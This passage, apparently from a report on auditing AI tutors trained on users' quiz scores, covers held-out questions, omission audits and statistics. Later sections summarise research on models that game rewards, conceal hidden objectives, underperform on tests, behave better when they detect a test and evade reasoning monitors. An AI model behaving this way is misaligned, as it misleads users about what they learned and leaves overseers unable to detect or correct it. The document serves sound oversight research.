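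The update had passed OpenAI's usual evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured flattery.

The episode is relevant to quizzes too. Before release, OpenAI had several sources of evidence and gave most weight to those that missed the problem. One of these was user approval in a live comparison, which could hardly expose a model that had learned to win approval. In the same way, more quizzes of the kind used in training could hardly expose a tutor that had learned to drill its users for them.

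### Tutors that nobody trained on the results

None of the field trials above trained a tutor on the scores it reported. Most of the tutors were general models following written instructions. LearnLM had extra training in teaching, but before the trial produced any scores. Chung and colleagues' exercise-picking algorithm was rewarded for matching difficulty to skill, not for exam results.

The trials therefore show how scores and learning relate before anyone optimizes the scores. The plain chatbot in Turkey raised practice scores without a matching gain in learning, even though it wasn't rewarded for those scores, which is a good reason not to use them as a reward. A trial in which early and later scores agree is less informative, because the agreement may not hold once a tutor is trained to raise quiz scores. This problem is called extremal Goodhart, and a field trial of a tutor without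 that training can't detect it, however large the trial is.

Measuring the effect would require several versions of one tutor, each trained for longer on the same immediate quiz. Researchers would randomly assign students to versions, give everyone that quiz, and test them again a few weeks later with transfer questions. If average quiz scores rose from 60% to 75% to 90% across three versions while delayed scores went from 50% to 56% to 51%, the harm would have begun after the second version. Shu and colleagues' trial of trained hints came closest to this design, but it compared different rewards rather than amounts of training.

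Such a trial would need many students. Oreopoulos and colleagues had roughly 3,000 under the three-in-a-row rule and still couldn't be confident about a 3-point difference on a single delayed question. A longer test would help, but each extra version of the tutor would need its own group of students.

Even the simpler step of testing whether learning lasts is rare. Of the 88 studies reviewed by Adak and colleagues, 77 evaluated teaching quality in some way, but only ten measured human learning, and only one of those ten tested transfer or delayed retention. Adak and colleagues caution that these shares aren't failure rates, since many of the studies were about grading models or simulated students and never claimed to show that anyone learned. But even among the 34 studies that reported some result for a learner or a task, only the same ten measured human learning, and only the same one tested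 whether it lasted or transferred.

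## Audits that test the user

A developer who trains a model on users' quiz scores can check the result by asking users questions that never counted towards the reward. Suppose that after training, users answer 85% of the rewarded questions correctly but only 70% of the held-out ones. If the two sets were equally hard before training, the 15-point gap is score inflation, and 70% is the better estimate of what users know.

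Validating the quiz before training can't replace the audit, because training can break the link between quiz scores and understanding (extremal Goodhart). *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of a handbook on testing, credits Koretz and Hamilton with showing that evidence from low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using a test for accountability. The audit therefore has to test users of the trained model and continue for as long as training does.

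### Audit questions inside the ordinary quiz

Most studies of score inflation in schools relied on a separate second test. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, list several drawbacks of this approach. The National Assessment of Educational Progress covers only three grades and doesn't run every year, second tests generally use a different scale from the first, and students may not try when nothing depends on the result. Koretz and Béguin instead propose a "self-monitoring assessment", which puts audit questions inside the high-stakes test.

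Choosing what to audit involves comparing two weights for each skill or fact. Its test weight is how much the score rises when people get better at it. Its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. On the blood-thinner quiz, the daily dose might be worth one point in ten and the danger of taking ibuprofen might be worth none, although knowing about that danger matters a great deal to whether the patient understands her drug. A content audit item tests something important that the quiz leaves out.

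A style audit item asks about familiar content in an unfamiliar form. Koretz and Béguin cite a test-preparation book that told Massachusetts students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 for questions on the Pythagorean theorem, because the answers were generally whole numbers. A triangle with a fractional side would expose students who knew only the ratios. Similarly, if the right option in a medical quiz is usually the most cautious one, a model could raise patients' scores by telling them to choose it.

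Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit questions enter the test.

| Audit questions | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same set from the first year | Their original difficulty is known | Authors can't yet know which shortcuts teachers will find, and teachers may learn the set |
| Several sets from the first year, used in rotation | Harder to prepare for | Needs more questions |
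| Added after two or more years | Can target known shortcuts | Can't directly measure inflation that has already happened |
| Some from the first year, more added later | Combines early measurement with later targeting | Takes up more of the test |
| Added later, and also given to students elsewhere who don't face the high-stakes test | Can recover the original difficulty | Costly, and those students may try less or follow another curriculum |

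An AI developer can avoid some of these trade-offs because it can save a copy of the model from before training and assign it to a random group of users, while schools can't bring back the teaching of five years ago. The users of the saved copy provide the comparison that Koretz and Béguin sought from students elsewhere. The developer can then write audit questions after seeing which shortcuts the model has learned and still measure score inflation since training began.

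A ten-question quiz might contain seven rewarded questions and three audit questions in random positions. Users wouldn't know which were which, so they should try equally hard on both. The software would drop the three audit answers before calculating the reward. It would also have to keep the audit questions out of the training data, along with any later chat in which a user asks the AI about one of them.

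In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) tried the method in New York State, where they already knew that mathematics scores were severely inflated. Average scores on the eighth-grade state test had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP scores rose in the four years spanning that period. The researchers expected the most inflation among students who had just missed the "Proficient" mark the year before, because schools gain most by getting those students over it. In all seven fourth-grade samples reliable enough to analyse, the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was larger for these students than for others.

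In seventh grade, however, most versions of the test showed little difference in difficulty between audit and ordinary questions, which suggested to the researchers that the audit questions weren't working. They had changed familiar questions slightly, so that a lower score would reflect only the loss of familiarity, but some of the changes may have been too small. An audit may therefore find no gap because it is too weak to detect one. A developer could test an audit by deliberately training a model to drill its users and seeing whether the audit detects the drilling.

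### Held-out questions from independent authors

The easiest way to get held-out questions is to write 400 and set half aside at random. The halves will be similar in difficulty, but they will also share their writers' habits, so a model that has learned those habits will do well on both. The programming model that Wen and colleagues trained passed simple tests it had never seen.

Question writers who know the subject but haven't seen the training quiz are less likely to repeat its usual topics and style. Their questions can detect teaching to the test, whether the model covers only those topics or coaches users on that style. The questions can also detect question steering if they are based on the subject rather than on transcripts.

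Held-out questions can miss two failures. They don't detect felt understanding, because a score doesn't show how sure the user felt. If they test only recall, a model that drills the user on every fact in the subject will also pass, as in the thirty-point example.

These audits mainly require experts' time to write questions and to replace them, since reusing questions makes the results less reliable even if nobody adds them to the reward. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a model, all with a true score of 70%, and audits each with 120 independent answers. Chance typically moves each result by about 4 points, so the best of the twenty will score around 78%. If the team releases that version and reports its score, it overstates users' knowledge by about 8 points. If the versions do differ, the team may also select one that happens to suit those particular questions. Testing the chosen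 version once on a fresh set of questions gives an unbiased score.

### Transfer questions

In *Supporting comprehension*, Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025) distinguish memory questions, which require readers to reproduce what a text said, from inference questions, which require them to connect its ideas or apply them to a new situation. A transfer question is an inference question for someone who has talked to an AI. It can detect the broad drilling that recall questions miss, because a memorised fact is often not enough to answer it.

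Changing only the numbers in a problem isn't enough to test understanding. In the experiments by Macina and colleagues, the simulated student could copy a solution and run the same steps on the variant. A better question changes which steps the person needs. Even such transfer questions don't measure overconfidence, and they detect question steering only if someone chose the topics independently of the conversation.

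These audits also take a lot of work, partly because a question's wording alone doesn't show whether it tests transfer. A question about ibuprofen tests a patient's memory if the AI warned her about ibuprofen, but may require reasoning if it didn't. The developer therefore needs several cases for each idea and has to check the transcript to pick one that didn't come up.

The answer format also affects scores. Hildenbrand and Wiley cite a study in which students picked the one true statement out of four 67% of the time, but judged all four correctly only 36% of the time when they had to assess each one separately. Some of that difference comes from guessing, which succeeds one time in four on the first version and one time in sixteen on the second. The rest may come from students with partial understanding, who can recognise the best option but can't reject the others.

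If transfer scores feed back into training, the model will gradually start teaching the cases in the questions. Asking about naproxen instead of ibuprofen helps only until the model drills patients on a list of painkillers. A patient who knows the list is safer, but her answer no longer shows that she could work out a case that isn't on it.

### Delayed tests

Testing users without the AI two weeks after the conversation can detect gains that soon disappear. Everyone forgets something, so the useful comparison is with people who talked to the untrained model. If the trained model's users lead by 20 points right after the conversation but by only 2 points two weeks later, most of the gain was temporary.

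Delayed tests work best with held-out or transfer questions, because a delay doesn't broaden what a test covers. If the later test repeats the ten rewarded questions, a well-drilled patient may still remember the answers, and the test will still omit topics that the AI avoided. Delayed tests measure felt understanding only if users also rate their confidence.

Taking the first quiz can also affect scores on the second. Hildenbrand and Wiley had 116 students read a thousand-word text about volcanoes and then either reread it or answer inference questions about it, without feedback. Two days later, those who had answered questions explained eruptions better than those who had reread the text, by more than half a standard deviation. In a second experiment, which ended with a short-answer test, only multiple-choice practice had a clear benefit. A good delayed score may therefore be partly due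 to the earlier quiz as well as to the AI. Giving the delayed test to some users who skipped the first quiz would separate the two effects.

The largest expense is persuading people to come back. If mainly confident patients reply, the average score will be too high, so the developer needs to compare the models' reply rates as well as their scores.

Delayed tests produce results slowly, which makes them inconvenient to use as a reward and so helps protect them from being gamed. If a developer did reward the model for scores on these tests, it could learn to give users a list of likely answers to reread beforehand. The list might be good for a patient, but her score would then measure the list as well as her understanding.

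### Teach-back with an independent grader

In an audit, the user explains the subject in her own words, and a person grades the explanation against points that experts chose in advance. The grader should not have seen the conversation, because someone who has just read a clear account of the subject may unconsciously fill in what the user left out. The grader also should not know which model the user used.

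Having to explain a topic can expose understanding that is only felt, as it did in the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth. A teach-back also detects question steering if the experts' list includes the topics the AI avoided. It is less reliable against drilling, especially because a grader who is kept from reading the transcript might not notice that the patient is repeating the AI's sentences word for word. Asking the patient about a case she didn't rehearse reduces this problem.

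Human grading is slow, and automatic grading needs checking before use. Hildenbrand and Wiley scored students' essays in two ways, with a human rubric covering five causal ideas and with latent semantic analysis, an older method that measures similarity to a model answer. The two scores correlated at only 0.44. Current language models may do much better, but a developer would have to show this for the subject in question.

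Rewarding a model for these grades would bring back teaching to the test in another form. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on what happens when schools depend on a scoring guide: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." If the grading list has five points, the model will learn to get users to mention those five.

### Predicted scores

The easiest audit to run adds one question. After the conversation but before seeing the quiz, the user predicts how many of its ten questions she will get right. Suppose users of the original model predict 7 and get 6, while users of the trained model predict 9 and get 7. Training has then raised scores by one question but predictions by two, though it would look like a success if only quiz scores were measured.

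The average gap between users' predicted and actual scores can hide errors that cancel out. If half the users predict three too many correct answers and half predict three too few, the average gap is zero, even though nobody judged their own knowledge well. Reporting the average size of the errors, regardless of direction, avoids this problem. Asking users how sure they are of each answer is better still, because it lets the developer count confident mistakes.

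Comparing users' predicted scores with their actual scores reveals growing overconfidence, but on rewarded questions it misses teaching to the test. A patient drilled on those questions may expect ten out of ten and get it, then expect ten on held-out questions and get six. The held-out questions must also cover any topics the AI avoided, or the comparison won't reveal question steering either.

People's predictions of how well they will do on a quiz depend partly on how hard they expect it to be, so a reward for accurate predictions would be easy to exploit. A model could correct overconfidence just by warning everyone that the quiz is full of trick questions, without teaching them anything.

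### How many answers an audit needs

For two groups of independent answers, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of correct answers. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. To detect 85% on rewarded questions against 70% on held-out ones takes about 120 answers per group. Detecting 85% against 80% takes about 900.

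Ten answers from one person aren't independent, because she may be a nurse, or tired, or have had an unusually good conversation, and any of these would affect all her answers. If answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the usual correction multiplies the number of answers needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 120 answers become about 340, from 34 people per group, and the smaller gap requires about 250 people per group. Giving each person both kinds of question can reduce these numbers, because a nurse's advantage raises both scores and largely cancels out of the gap.

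Extra users can't make up for too few questions. If the difficulty of questions varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, average scores on two random sets of ten questions can easily differ by 7 points, even with a million users. Independent authors may also write harder questions. The developer therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same questions after talking to a model not trained on the score.

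| | Rewarded questions | Held-out questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's users | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| Trained model's users | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Gain from training | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points |

In this example, the held-out questions were 5 points harder from the start, so only 10 of the 15 points are inflation. The trained model's users also scored 10 points higher on the held-out questions, so they learned something. Koretz and Béguin recommend comparing differences this way when the original difficulty of the audit questions is unknown. This method takes more data, because detecting the 10-point change in the gap requires about 630 independent answers in each of the four groups. It is also less reliable near 100%, where scores have little room to differ.

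### Who should write and keep the questions

Koretz and Béguin point out that everyone in a test-based school system has an incentive to raise scores as much as possible, and that audit questions can only reduce the measured gains or leave them unchanged. They conclude that adopting audit questions requires a change in policy or a third party with no stake in the gains. A company that hopes to advertise how well its users understand has a similar conflict of interest. A university or medical college could write and keep the questions, run the audit, and publish the questions after retiring them.

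The third party should also decide beforehand what counts as failure. After the No Child Left Behind law passed, a panel concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state's own test. By that standard, a model would pass if its users gained 20 points on rewarded questions and one point on the audit. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel treated the design of the state test as the goal, because it accepted differences in format as an explanation for a discrepancy between the two tests.

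Grading needs the same independence. Andrews (2016), in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*, reports that graders of New York's high school exit exams raised the scores of 40% of students who had fallen just short. The practice disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

An AI audit must keep its questions secret, because any user can repeat a question to the AI. The custodian should also retire questions after a limited number of uses. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a dissenting account of American testing, blames score inflation on lax test security, whatever the stakes. If that is right, secrecy should prevent most of it. But secrecy can't protect a predictable quiz, because a model can learn what the quiz favours from the rewards alone.

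### Whether a finite test can measure understanding

No finite set of questions can test everything involved in understanding something. Koretz and Béguin similarly argue that even a school test that covers every official standard may leave most of the relevant skills untested, because most standards can take many different forms.

The objection is strongest against claims about one person. Ten questions can't establish that a patient understands her drug. An audit of a model can cover more because it can spread a large pool of questions over many people. If 500 users each answer ten questions drawn at random from a pool of 500, each question gets about ten answers. A neglected topic with five questions in the pool gets about fifty answers, which is enough to reveal a large weakness even though each user answered only 2% of the pool.

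The question pool still leaves out whatever its writers didn't think to ask, so passing the audit can't prove that users understand. But failing it can be informative even without a complete definition of understanding. If training raises scores on the rewarded questions much more than on other important questions about the same drug, users have learned less than their quiz results suggest.

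## Audits that examine conversations and the model

If people who talked to the trained model do badly on a held-out question about ibuprofen, quiz answers alone can't show whether the model explained the danger badly, steered the conversation away from it or never mentioned it. And quiz scores probably won't fall if the model talks a patient out of asking whether she can keep rock climbing on a blood thinner, because few question writers would think of rock climbing.

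The conversations contain much of this missing evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models by reinforcement learning, points out that developers can't detect exploitation of a reward from the reward alone, because exploitation raises the reward. A log of what the model did can expose the problem and help explain its cause. Developers can also reexamine old logs when they have new questions.

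### Comparing the explanation with the quiz

An auditor can look for teaching to the test by dividing the subject into points, such as the dose, the signs of internal bleeding and the danger of other medicines, and counting how many words the model devotes to each. Some overlap with the rewarded quiz is healthy, because a good quiz and a good explanation should both cover the important points. The auditor therefore needs a second quiz on equally important points that were never rewarded. If the original model devotes 40% of its words to each quiz's points, and the trained model devotes 70% to the rewarded quiz's points and 15% to the other's, the explanations have moved towards the reward and away from equally important material.

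The model's wording can also be a sign of drilling. Suppose the answer key contains the phrase "black or tarry stools". If the original model varied its description and the trained model uses exactly that phrase with nearly every patient, patients may be learning to recognise an answer. The model can learn such a phrase from the rewards without seeing the key.

Comparing the explanation with the quiz is useless when a system writes the quiz from the transcript. The quiz will then match the explanation even if the model avoided some topics, so the auditor needs a list of topics from a source other than the transcript.

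### Facts that nobody raised

Before reading any conversations, experts in an omission audit list the facts a person needs to make the decision. The auditor then records whether, in each conversation, the AI explained each fact, dismissed a question about it or left it out. Some omissions are sensible, such as not explaining to a nurse what a stroke is, so the auditor should compare the trained model's rates with the original model's.

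Auditors have to look for omissions as well as errors, because checking only whether the AI's statements are true could miss a lot. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scored 30 models against checklists for individual patients. During work-up, the initial investigation of a possible cancer, the rate of omitted decisions was 33.4% and the rate of wrong decisions was 0.3%. During staging, which establishes how far a cancer has spread, the rates were 3.1% and 48.2%.

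As with the consent quizzes, an average score can hide the most important omission. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a study in which models covered low-stakes administrative points well but often left out safety-critical ones, such as warnings against an unsuitable treatment. The review recommends capping the total score when a safety-critical point is missing, so that good coverage elsewhere can't make up for it.

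Reading thousands of conversations takes a long time, so developers will want a language model to do it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well such judges detect missing facts. They built 500 pairs of notes about medical consultations. The notes in each pair were identical except that one had a fact removed, added or altered. The judge was also given the consultation, and should have scored the changed note lower. Across eight designs, judges scored it lower in 79% to 94% of the pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with a removed fact. Guessing would give 50%.

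Changing the instructions or taking votes among judges didn't produce usable detection. Detection improved when the judge listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, which gave it something specific to check. But the two methods that did this caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and raised false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of intact notes. Physicians in an earlier study cited by Fox and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be particular to machine judges.

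A comprehension audit is harder in one way, because a topic that neither the AI nor the patient raised isn't in the transcript, so the judge would have to know independently that it matters. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing three model judges with clinicians on answers to patients' medical questions. The judges' chance of scoring a complete answer higher than an incomplete one ranged from 49% to 66%, depending on the model, the instructions and the questions. On one set of questions, judges that wrote their own checklists did no better than chance. When judges and clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

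Experts should therefore write the list and grade each fact's importance by a written standard. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading importance without such a standard agreed little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.66 with a written standard, although the researchers had also changed the pair of models and the facts being graded. A model can then check the listed facts one at a time, while people reread a sample of conversations to estimate how much the model misses.

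### Changes in the tutor's moves

An auditor can also classify the AI's turns by what they do and count each type before and after training. Macina and colleagues discovered this way that their tutor had stopped asking students to work independently. For a health assistant, the categories might include explaining a risk, reassuring the patient, deferring a question to the doctor and proposing a new topic. A rise in deferrals and new topics right after hard questions would suggest question steering.

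An auditor can't tell from the count alone whether a change is bad, and human teachers aren't a safe standard for comparison. The human tutors in Macina and colleagues' comparison spent roughly 29% of their moves giving answers or working through the problem with the student. Training moved the AI tutor away from that mix, largely for the better, cutting its share of answer-giving from 15.5% to 2.2%.

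Praise and encouragement barely changed, rising from 1.7% to 2.0% of moves, as one would expect from a reward that ignored how students felt. After training on self-rated understanding, a sharp rise in that category would be an early sign of flattery. To establish that users had become overconfident, the auditor would also need their predicted and actual scores.

### Comparing what users ask

The most direct check for question steering is to randomly assign users to the trained model or a reference model, such as the copy saved before training, and compare the topics they ask about. Without random assignment, the topics might differ because the new version attracted different users or ran during a week when a drug was in the news.

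The figures in this example are invented. A developer assigns 1,000 patients to each model. "Asked" is the share of patients who asked about a topic after the AI's first reply, and "explained" is the share to whom the AI explained it, whether or not they asked.

| Topic | Asked, reference | Asked, trained | Explained, reference | Explained, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed tablets | 30% | 45% | 60% | 80% |
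| Other medicines | 25% | 12% | 55% | 90% |
| Weighing stroke against bleeding | 40% | 22% | 75% | 38% |

Questions about other medicines fell by half, but this looks harmless, because the trained model usually explained the topic and patients had less need to ask. Questions about weighing the two risks also fell by almost half, and so did explanations. The difference in questions is 18 percentage points, and its standard error is

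√(0.40 × 0.60/1,000 + 0.22 × 0.78/1,000) ≈ 0.020

or 2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 22 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation. The auditor should now read conversations on this topic to see whether the model deflected questions or discouraged them in some subtler way.

The percentages should include everyone assigned to each model, even patients who left after one message, because a model can also raise its score by driving away confused users. Patients ask their first questions before seeing any reply, so those questions should be similar in both groups, and a clear difference would suggest faulty assignment. If the auditor compares 20 topics and flags a difference whenever one at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, about one topic will look suspicious even if nothing has changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% for each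 topic keeps the risk of any false alarm at about 5%.

People take cues for their next question from what they have just read. *The Power of Framing* (2025) found that people's follow-up searches were slightly more similar to the headlines they had seen than to shuffled headlines. The difference was 0.036 on a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1. An auditor could use the same kind of measure to check whether users' questions resemble the AI's previous reply more closely after training.

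In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a comparison much like the invented one with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post. Some saw ordinary search results, while others also saw an AI-written answer above them. Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often, and their searches leaned slightly towards popular topics. The evidence for this lean depended on how the researchers classified short searches. The difference was statistically significant when they matched each search to its closest topic (p = 0.002), but not when they used their main topic model (p = 0.15). An auditor should therefore choose the classification before seeing the results.

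Lee and colleagues compared the average popularity of topics, which could stay the same even if readers stopped asking about one important subject. A steering audit therefore has to compare topics individually. Someone independent should also keep the assignment records, because in this study the publisher reported that assignment didn't depend on readers' characteristics but didn't disclose the code or logs. Those characteristics did predict assignment very slightly, though adjusting for them left the main results similar.

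### Changing what the model expects to be tested

An auditor can also experiment on the model. Suppose she simulates the same patient in two conversations, telling the model in one that the developer's quiz will cover other medicines and in the other that it won't. The patient needs the same information both times, so the model should warn about ibuprofen in both conversations. If over many trials it gives the warning 90% of the time when the quiz covers other medicines and 50% of the time when it doesn't, the model is fitting its explanation to the quiz.

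A change could also occur because the model treats a description of the quiz as a request to cover its contents. When Macina and colleagues included the grading criteria in the tutor's instructions in test conversations, Claude Opus 4.8's score for pushing students to reason rigorously rose from 0.48 to 0.92 out of 1. That increase doesn't mean the model had learned to raise its scores at students' expense.

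*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons for not relying on instructions. A model may disbelieve an implausible claim about its grader, or recognise it as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The grader and the leaders were made to disagree because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might infer that everyone else wants it too.

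They applied this to a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training. In a programming task where it had promised to be honest, it broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the large gap came mainly from the drop when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty.

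For a comprehension audit, the documents could first say that the quiz ignores other medicines but doctors want patients to hear about them, and then say that the quiz covers other medicines but doctors don't want patients to hear about them. The method worked on programming models that Højmark and colleagues had deliberately trained to please a known party. Most of their tests involved code, so a developer would have to validate the method again for explanations.

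A model may still teach to the test even if its explanation stays the same. Højmark and colleagues measure whether a model acts on what it expects a grader to reward, but training can make drilling a habit without any such expectation. Before training, Macina and colleagues' tutor changed its moves a lot when its instructions included the grading criteria, but after training it barely changed them. A model that has learned to drill patients might be just as unresponsive to its instructions.

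A developer can detect such habits by varying the quiz during training. The developer trains some copies of a model on a quiz about the dose and missed tablets, and others on a quiz about other medicines and signs of bleeding. If each copy neglects the topics on the other quiz, the reward is shaping which topics the model covers. To look for question steering, the developer could instead draw the quiz from the transcript for some copies and from a fixed list for others, then compare which topics come up.

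This takes a lot of compute, because one training run per quiz isn't enough. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small models on programming tasks with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts exploited one. Even with identical settings, the typical time in one set of five runs differed from that in another set of five by 23.5% on average. Their simulator, built from ten runs of a smaller model, predicted the time with an error of only 11.3%. A similar forecast could help auditors decide when to audit a tutor, but it would first require a reliable way to detect drilling or steering.

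### Searching for a learned objective

An auditor can search for a hidden objective that a model has learned without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) set up such a search as a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

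One technique from that work has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what kind of conversations it was trained on. A tutor that keeps writing user messages that recite quiz answers would deserve a closer look. The type of access also matters. In a later auditing game, auditors who could only send messages and read the replies couldn't identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

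People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit it. An agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Audits succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

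Some of the hidden behaviours resemble the failures of a comprehension reward. The agent reliably found flattery through chat alone. In 60 of 64 attempts, it also used only chat to find a concern for animals that led the model to withhold information from some users. It had more trouble with a model that wrote the expected test results into its programs and presented them as complete solutions, which is similar to teaching to the test. One tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to the format of programming tests, but the agent didn't follow up on this clue.

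Success also depended on how the researchers had created the behaviour, averaging 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. A developer's failure to find a behaviour is therefore not good evidence that it is absent. The researchers deliberately trained each behaviour into the model through narrow training, and they suspect that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to detect. A tutor could pick up drilling diffusely, over thousands of conversations.

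### When the auditor and the model share a weakness

If similar models supply the reward and the audit, both may make the same mistakes. In one comparison by DeLucia and colleagues, a language model applied clinicians' checklists to produce the "correct" verdicts. Other models using the same checklists then appeared to be excellent judges, scoring between 0.85 and 0.93 where chance is 0.5, but the team excluded these results as circular. An auditor should use a different model from the one in the reward, and check its verdicts against the judgments of people who haven't seen either model's verdicts.

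Audit results also have to be kept out of the reward. Deng and colleagues note that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide the monitored behaviour rather than stop it.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a conflict between a grader's and a user's wishes as a test and sided with the user, so it may pursue rewards more elsewhere than its behaviour there suggested. Audits of ordinary conversations largely avoid this problem, because users have their own reasons for asking and the auditor reads the conversations afterwards.

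Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but it can miss problems. In Højmark and colleagues' test conversations, two versions of o3 discussed their graders in 30% to 32% of cases and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so they took some of those actions without discussing the grader. Methods that read internal activity can also miss problems, as Wen and colleagues found with their detector.

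OpenAI's September 2026 *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in its other evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company still concludes that developers need audits that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. An audit that compares what patients asked with what the AI explained doesn't depend on that reasoning.

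### The three failures against each audit

In the table, "demonstrated" means researchers have exposed the failure with this audit or a close equivalent, though not in an AI trained on real users' comprehension scores. "Plausible" means there is good reason to expect the audit to work, but no such demonstration exists. "Would fail" means the audit alone doesn't collect the evidence needed to expose the failure.

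Held-out questions have exposed teaching to the test in schools. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, separate tests revealed that a model had written easy tests for itself. The experiment had no users asking or answering questions, so the table lists question steering as only plausible for this audit. No audit has yet found a model steering real users' questions to raise a comprehension score. Reading and sorting tutors' moves has shown tutors giving answers to simulated students. The evidence on felt understanding comes from people who rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a device, and from students in Turkey who wrongly thought a tutor had improved their exam results.

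| Audit | Teaching to the test | Felt understanding | Question steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions by independent authors | Demonstrated | Would fail | Plausible |
| Transfer questions on independently chosen topics | Plausible | Would fail | Plausible |
| Delayed test with the rewarded questions | Plausible | Would fail | Would fail |
| Teach-back with an independent grader | Plausible | Demonstrated | Plausible |
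| Predicted against actual scores on rewarded questions | Would fail | Demonstrated | Would fail |
| Explanation compared with a fixed quiz | Plausible | Would fail | Would fail |
| Experts' list of necessary facts | Plausible | Would fail | Plausible |
| Tutor's moves before and after training | Demonstrated | Plausible | Plausible |
| Users' questions under random assignment | Would fail | Would fail | Plausible |
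| Telling the model what will be tested | Plausible | Would fail | Plausible |
| Training copies on different quizzes | Plausible | Would fail | Plausible |
| Search for a learned objective | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
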